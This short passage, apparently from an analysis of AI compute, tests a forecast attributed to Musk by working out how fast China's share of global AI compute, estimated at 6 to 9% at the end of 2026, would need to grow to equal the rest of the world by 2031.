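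Musk's forecast requires much more than that. China will probably have 6 to 9% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2026. To equal the rest of the world combined by the end of 2031, its compute would have to grow 1.6 to 1.7 times as fast as everyone else's in each of those five years. If everyone else's compute grew 1.5-fold a year, China's would need to grow about 2.5-fold.
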